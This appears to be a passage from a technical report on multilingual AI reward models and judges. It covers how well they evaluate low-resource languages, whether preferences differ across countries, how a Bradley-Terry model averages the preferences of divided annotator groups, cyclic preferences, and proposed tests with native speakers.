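Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, trained judges with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. They gathered existing preference and knowledge datasets, including HelpSteer3-Preference, and had a larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, write out its reasoning and a verdict for each example in three ways: with instructions and reasoning in English, with instructions in the target language and reasoning in English, and with both in the target language. The researchers kept only examples for which all three verdicts were correct, and removed those that a smaller model solved every time.

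The mR3 judges reportedly match or beat GPT-OSS-120B on multilingual benchmarks while being up to nine times smaller. English remained the best language for instructions and reasoning, but training considerably improved the judges' reasoning in other languages. In a separate study of 12 languages, 20 annotators often preferred mR3's explanations to those of other reward models, even in some very low-resource languages missing from its training data. A convincing explanation may still lead to the wrong verdict, so this finding is weaker evidence than agreement on which answer is better.

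The filtering may also limit what mR3 can learn about the languages in which the larger model performs poorly. It removes every example that the larger model gets wrong in the target language, so it will remove the most examples in those languages. Training on the remaining examples can pass on the larger model's abilities but can't easily correct its weaknesses.

Ordinary language models have improved as well. Before any mR3 training, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 86.6% on M-RewardBench, only about two points below its 88.8% on the English original and higher than GPT-4 Turbo's multilingual score two years ago. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 84.5% on M-RewardBench but 68.8% on IndoPref, an Indonesian preference benchmark. The benchmarks may differ in difficulty for many reasons, but the gap suggests that a single score is not a reliable measure of how well a judge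 understands Indonesian preferences.

All the evaluators in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. The small Icelandic comparison described earlier included a 2026 model, Claude Fable 5, but a judge can match native speakers' overall percentage without agreeing with them on individual pairs.

### A test with native speakers

The missing evidence is a set of native speakers' comparisons of answers written directly in languages such as Bodo, Santali and Yoruba. Some pairs should differ in accuracy and others in how natural the language is, because an evaluator might recognise only differences in accuracy. Several people should compare each pair independently, to show how much agreement to expect from an automated judge. If two Santali speakers agree on only 75% of pairs, we shouldn't expect the judge to agree with either of them 95% of the time.

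Such a test would not have to be enormous. If two evaluators differ in accuracy by five percentage points, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the pairs, about 620 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Checking only that an evaluator does better than guessing would take far fewer.

Bilingual annotators could help measure the offset between languages by comparing Santali and English answers to the same question. Evaluators should also score both answers in every pair, so that researchers can tell whether a model scores all answers in a language too high or fails to detect the bad ones.

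Until someone runs such tests, the evidence supports using a strong judge for languages such as Norwegian, Greek or Kazakh, after a small check with native speakers. There is little reason to trust the same judge in Santali, where the problem would go beyond the scale of its scores. If a judge can't reliably pick the better answer, the policy can't learn anything useful from it, whichever training method the developer uses.

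## Do speakers of different languages want different answers?

A reward model that handles Norwegian perfectly can still reward the wrong answers if Norwegians' preferences differ from the ones it was trained on. Anyone who reuses an English reward model for Norwegian is assuming that speakers of both languages want the same answers. Wide coverage in the English data doesn't solve this problem. For example, English pairs that differ in formality show how much English speakers value formality, but Norwegians could value it much less.

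### What could differ

People in different countries sometimes need different answers even though their preferences are the same. A Norwegian and an American asking about tax relief for a home office need answers based on different laws, but both want the correct answer. The weight an evaluator gives to accuracy therefore carries over, and it needs only the local facts to judge each answer. Arithmetic and program code don't require local facts.

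Tone is more likely to vary. Two readers can agree that an answer is correct and still disagree about whether it is rude. German writers also have to choose between a formal and an informal word for "you", a choice that English preference pairs can't contain. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) builds on an earlier human study in which Latin Americans expressed more emotions that connect people and European Americans expressed more emotions that set a person apart. People used to the Latin American style may want a warmer reply to bad news, but the human study measured which emotions people express, not which answers they choose.

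### Surveys across countries

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. They asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

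Before the conversations, participants also rated the importance of several qualities in a model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness had average ratings between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of about 15. Reflecting the participant's own values had an average rating of 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Participants broadly agreed that the first three qualities were important, but disagreed more about whether a model should reflect their values.

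In PRISM, the models' rankings differed somewhat between regions. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. But the order of the top ten also changed between random samples of 100 people, so some of these regional differences may be due to chance. Disagreement within one country was clearer. In the American sample, even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others (chance would give 25%). All the participants spoke English, so PRISM allows comparisons between countries but not between languages.

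For Meta's Community Alignment project, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the polling company YouGov ran a survey in several languages, with 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with a toast, and chose among four answers to each. In most sets, one answer was a model's default, one was balanced, and two stood at opposite ends of a scale of values, either from traditional to secular or from security to self-expression. Professional translators put everything into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

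People's average scores on each scale varied widely within every country, but the distributions looked similar in all five, and the two scales did not explain differences between countries. This is the best evidence that preferences carry over between languages, because the samples were nationally representative and people judged actual answers.

The survey covers only part of the question, though. The researchers suggest that the similarity may arise because the requests were everyday and non-political. They also left some requests untranslated, such as one about an American university entrance test, because these didn't suit other countries. Since all the answers were originally in English, the survey provides little evidence about forms of address or how people in each country would naturally phrase things.

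A smaller study, *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), collected over 2,100 choices between morals for stories in 14 languages. It varied whether a moral belonged to the story and whether it came from the reader's own culture. In every condition, readers preferred morals written by language models to those written by people. Machine-written text evidently appeals broadly, which could hide cultural differences when every candidate answer comes from a model.

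A modest difference between countries can reverse which answer a reward model favours when opinion within each country is almost evenly divided. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another prefer the formal answer. Two people from the same country disagree 48% of the time and two from different countries 52%, so nationality hardly predicts disagreement. But the majorities prefer opposite answers, so a reward model fitted to the first country's preferences would give formality a weight of 0.41, and one fitted to the second's would give it −0.41.

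### When the candidate answers are too similar

Native annotators can express a preference only if the answers they compare differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also gave their 60 requests to 21 language models, whose English answers clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends of the two scales. Only 41% of the human scores fell within the range of the models' scores. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one was traditional in 15% of cases and at least one stressed security in 30%.

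Coverage of traditional values is therefore poor, whoever labels the answers. To fix this, the researchers asked one model for four answers at once that "represent diverse values", which raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. They then tried to train models towards each set of values. Models fine-tuned on ordinary candidate answers beat the originals only about half the time, while those fine-tuned on the more varied answers won around 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o both labelled the pairs and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the more varied answers made the values learnable, but it doesn't show whether people liked the outcome.

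The team used the same technique to collect a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English, from 3,603 annotators in the five countries. Developers working in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi therefore have much more preference data available than those working in Norwegian.

### Local and global harms

What counts as harmful depends partly on law and history. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), paid native speakers of eight languages wrote 7,419 prompts that invite harmful answers, and labelled each harm as global or local. A request for help with self-harm counts as global, while a Filipino prompt about why the Badjao, an indigenous group, shouldn't receive an education counts as local. The annotators labelled 34% of the prompts local, and the share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

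The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on preference pairs, 15% of which were about safety. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers harmful in six of the languages. Before training, the rates were about 26% for local prompts and 36% for global ones.

| Safety examples used in training | Harmful answers to local prompts | Harmful answers to global prompts |
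| --- | --- | --- |
| Global harms only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local harms only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on examples of either local or global harm also reduced the other kind, so a lot of what a model learns about harm is general. Oddly, training on local examples alone worked best even for global harms. The differences were smaller with supervised fine-tuning, so I wouldn't rely much on the exact ranking.

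The Badjao example suggests one reason for the transfer. A Norwegian who knew who the Badjao were would probably object to the question too, so the difference is mostly in local knowledge. A joke about a king or advice about alcohol may be a better example of differing standards. The split into local and global harms doesn't separate such cases from those that only require local knowledge.

### One score for a divided group

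Suppose 70% of Norwegian annotators prefer the formal answer nine times in ten, and the other 30% prefer the informal one nine times in ten. In the pooled data, people choose the formal answer with probability

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

A Bradley-Terry model turns this into a score gap of ln(0.66/0.34), which by coincidence is also 0.66.

| Annotators | Choose the formal answer | Score gap in favour of formality |
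| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 90% | 2.20 |
| Minority | 10% | −2.20 |
| Pooled | 66% | 0.66 |

The pooled score is wrong for both groups and has the wrong sign for the minority. Training can then exaggerate the pooled preference. If the two answers start equally likely and the drift penalty β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the formal answer about 760 times as often as the informal one.

If the two groups spoke different languages, the reward model could avoid this averaging. Its score depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so with enough comparisons in each language, it can learn to reward formality in one and penalise it in the other. But two groups of Norwegians write their prompts in the same language, so the model may be unable to distinguish them. Collecting data in the target language can therefore help the model learn how preferences differ between languages, but it doesn't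 resolve disagreements among Norwegians.

A developer can at least find out whether such groups exist by having each annotator judge several similar pairs. In the example, a person makes the same choice on two such pairs 82% of the time. If everyone instead had the same 66% chance of choosing the more formal answer, this would happen 55% of the time. A developer can't distinguish these situations with only one comparison per person. The median annotator made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM.

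Who the annotators are also matters. Kirk and colleagues simulated using the ratings of 100 people to choose a single model for all Americans. Using only men's ratings tended to leave other people worse off. Using only white participants' ratings seemed to produce good choices for the population as a whole, but worse ones for people who weren't white.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Pooling can also produce preferences that no set of scores can represent. Imagine three equal groups of annotators with these rankings:

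- brief, friendly, thorough
- friendly, thorough, brief
- thorough, brief, friendly

Even if every annotator is consistent, two thirds can prefer the brief answer to the friendly one, two thirds the friendly one to the thorough one, and two thirds the thorough one to the brief one. No single set of scores can match these majorities, because each answer would have to score higher than itself. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. One person's choices can also form a cycle if different qualities stand out in different comparisons.

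Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that gives each answer a list of numbers instead of one. In the smallest version, answer 1 gets (a₁, b₁), answer 2 gets (a₂, b₂), and

P(answer 1 over answer 2) = σ(a₁b₂ − b₁a₂).

If b is 1 for every answer, this reduces to σ(a₁ − a₂), the Bradley-Terry model. If the three answers instead sit at equal distances around a circle with a radius of about 0.89, each beats the next with a probability of two thirds, as in the example. Longer lists can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

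The researchers built four sets of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers with AI ratings. In one set, honesty beat truthfulness, truthfulness beat helpfulness and helpfulness beat honesty. The general model predicted 100% of the choices in each set, while Bradley-Terry models predicted 50.0% to 62.9%. Any single ranking can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so 62.9% is close to the limit of 67%, although the paper compares the Bradley-Terry results with random guessing. Because the researchers constructed the cycles, the result doesn't show how often people's real choices form them.

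The general model also did better on ordinary English preferences. With the same training set of roughly 80,000 pairs and a 2-billion-parameter base model, it scored 82.3% on RewardBench, against 74.9% for Bradley-Terry. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the lead was only 1.3 points. Policies trained with the general model beat GPT-4 Turbo more often than the Bradley-Terry policies did, but their answers were longer. Their length-adjusted win rates were lower than those of the Bradley-Terry policies in 10 of 12 comparisons.

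None of this removes the need for data. The paper's "linear complexity" refers to computing time. Comparing K answers takes K passes through the model, whereas models that read two answers together need on the order of K² passes. The general model has to learn more numbers for each answer, and it needs the same coverage. Higher accuracy from the same pairs might let a developer use fewer, but the experiments didn't vary the amount of data. The model also doesn't help the minority in the formality example, because it would correctly predict the pooled 66% and still favour formality for everyone.

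### Whose preferences AI judges reproduce

*Challenges and Recommendations*, the review of multilingual judges discussed earlier, treats linguistic and cultural competence as separate because a judge could have one without the other. The largest test of cultural competence is CARB, from *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Its 8,576 questions cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and language (including idioms) across ten cultures. An evaluator has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25%. The table shows results for two judges and two trained reward models.

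| Evaluator | Type | English | German | Vietnamese | Average of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 235B | Judge | 71.5% | 83.4% | 78.4% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Judge | 71.5% | 85.3% | 73.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B | Reward model | 75.9% | 78.1% | 69.9% | 73.0% |
| INF-ORM Llama 3.1 70B | Reward model | 77.5% | 75.3% | 64.3% | 71.0% |

The questions differ between cultures, so the columns aren't equally hard. But INF-ORM beats Qwen3 by 6 points in English and trails it by 14 in Vietnamese, as one would expect if its reward training made it dependent on English. Questions about values were the hardest. When the researchers altered the answers, the weaker evaluators were more sensitive to a change of language or the removal of a country's name than to a change in cultural content.

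CARB measures knowledge about cultures more than agreement with their members. Language models wrote the preferred answers from reference material about the culture in question and the rejected answers from material about a different one, and annotators checked a sample. The test also marks one answer as correct for a whole culture, even on questions of values, although the Community Alignment survey found people in every country divided.

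Training on suitable comparisons seems to help. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, one 7-billion-parameter judge's score rose from 54.6% to 75.5% after retraining on data that included cultural preferences, about level with Qwen3 235B. *CRISP* (2026) trained reward models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on culture-specific preferences. When used to select the best of several answers, these models beat much larger general reward models on both cultural benchmarks. Some of these gains may come from practice at this kind of question, but they suggest that general preference data miss some cultural preferences.

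Evidence from real annotators is mixed. *Jury Duty* (2026) compared image judges' ratings with those of American and Chinese annotators. On average, the judges followed the American consensus for American images and the Chinese consensus for Chinese ones, so they weren't simply applying American taste to everything. This doesn't show how they would rate an American image for a Chinese viewer.

Model judges and people differed more on harm. In Aakanksha and colleagues' study, native speakers called 56.7% of the untrained model's answers harmful, while GPT-4 called only 30.8% harmful. The two agreed on 66.8% of answers, which the researchers describe as high agreement. Chance alone would produce about 47%, given how often each said "harmful". If the percentages refer to the same answers, only the person found the answer harmful in about nine in ten disagreements. We can't attribute the gap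 to local preferences alone, because the annotators also saw the hostile prompts and may have reacted to those, and the figures combine English with five other languages.

Other evidence is indirect. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models gave similar answers to opinion surveys, but that these answers consistently matched those of some countries poorly, including Bangladesh, Egypt and Myanmar. This finding may not carry over to everyday requests, because in the Community Alignment results, values that separate countries in surveys did not separate them in such requests. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) used Llama and DeepSeek to judge whether other models' advice was too individualist. It cautions that the judges may share the bias and recommends checking them against native speakers from each culture.

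### Testing judges where countries disagree

A judge can have high overall accuracy without following local preferences. If the American and Norwegian majorities disagree on 100 of 1,000 pairs, a judge that always agreed with the American majority would still match the Norwegian one 90% of the time. It would match the Norwegian majority on none of the 100 disputed pairs, which are the only ones that show whose preferences it follows.

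Translating preference pairs and checking whether a judge's choice stays the same doesn't show whether speakers of different languages want different answers. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) tests four judges this way, with 13,408 judgements, and assumes that translation preserves the right choice. That assumption is reasonable for arithmetic, but when the question is which answer is more polite, a judge whose choice changes with the language might be matching what readers of each language prefer.

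A decisive test would have people in both countries compare the same answers and check which country's majority the judge agrees with on the disputed pairs. It would need many annotators per pair. If 60% of a country prefers one answer, a panel of 11 people gets the majority wrong about a quarter of the time, so many apparent disputes between countries would be due to sampling error. Researchers could use half the annotators to find the disputed pairs and the other half to score the judge.

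Studies also need to separate the effect of language from the effect of country. Bilingual Norwegians could judge some pairs in English and others in Norwegian, with the order and the version of each pair assigned at random. *Whose Norms?* (2026) also has a useful design, giving people situations set in their own country, a similar one and a distant one, and asking separately about social expectations and personal preference. For factual mistakes about a culture, *JuICE* (2026) compares judges with people who marked the exact passages that were wrong, so a judge gets no credit for rejecting an answer for an unrelated reason.

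The developer should test the judge twice, once with only the prompt and answers and once with an added sentence naming the reader's country. If the judge's choices match the Norwegian majority's only with that sentence, the developer can add it to the judge's instructions. If they match the American majority's both times, the developer needs Norwegian comparisons, at least for the kinds of question on which the two countries disagree.
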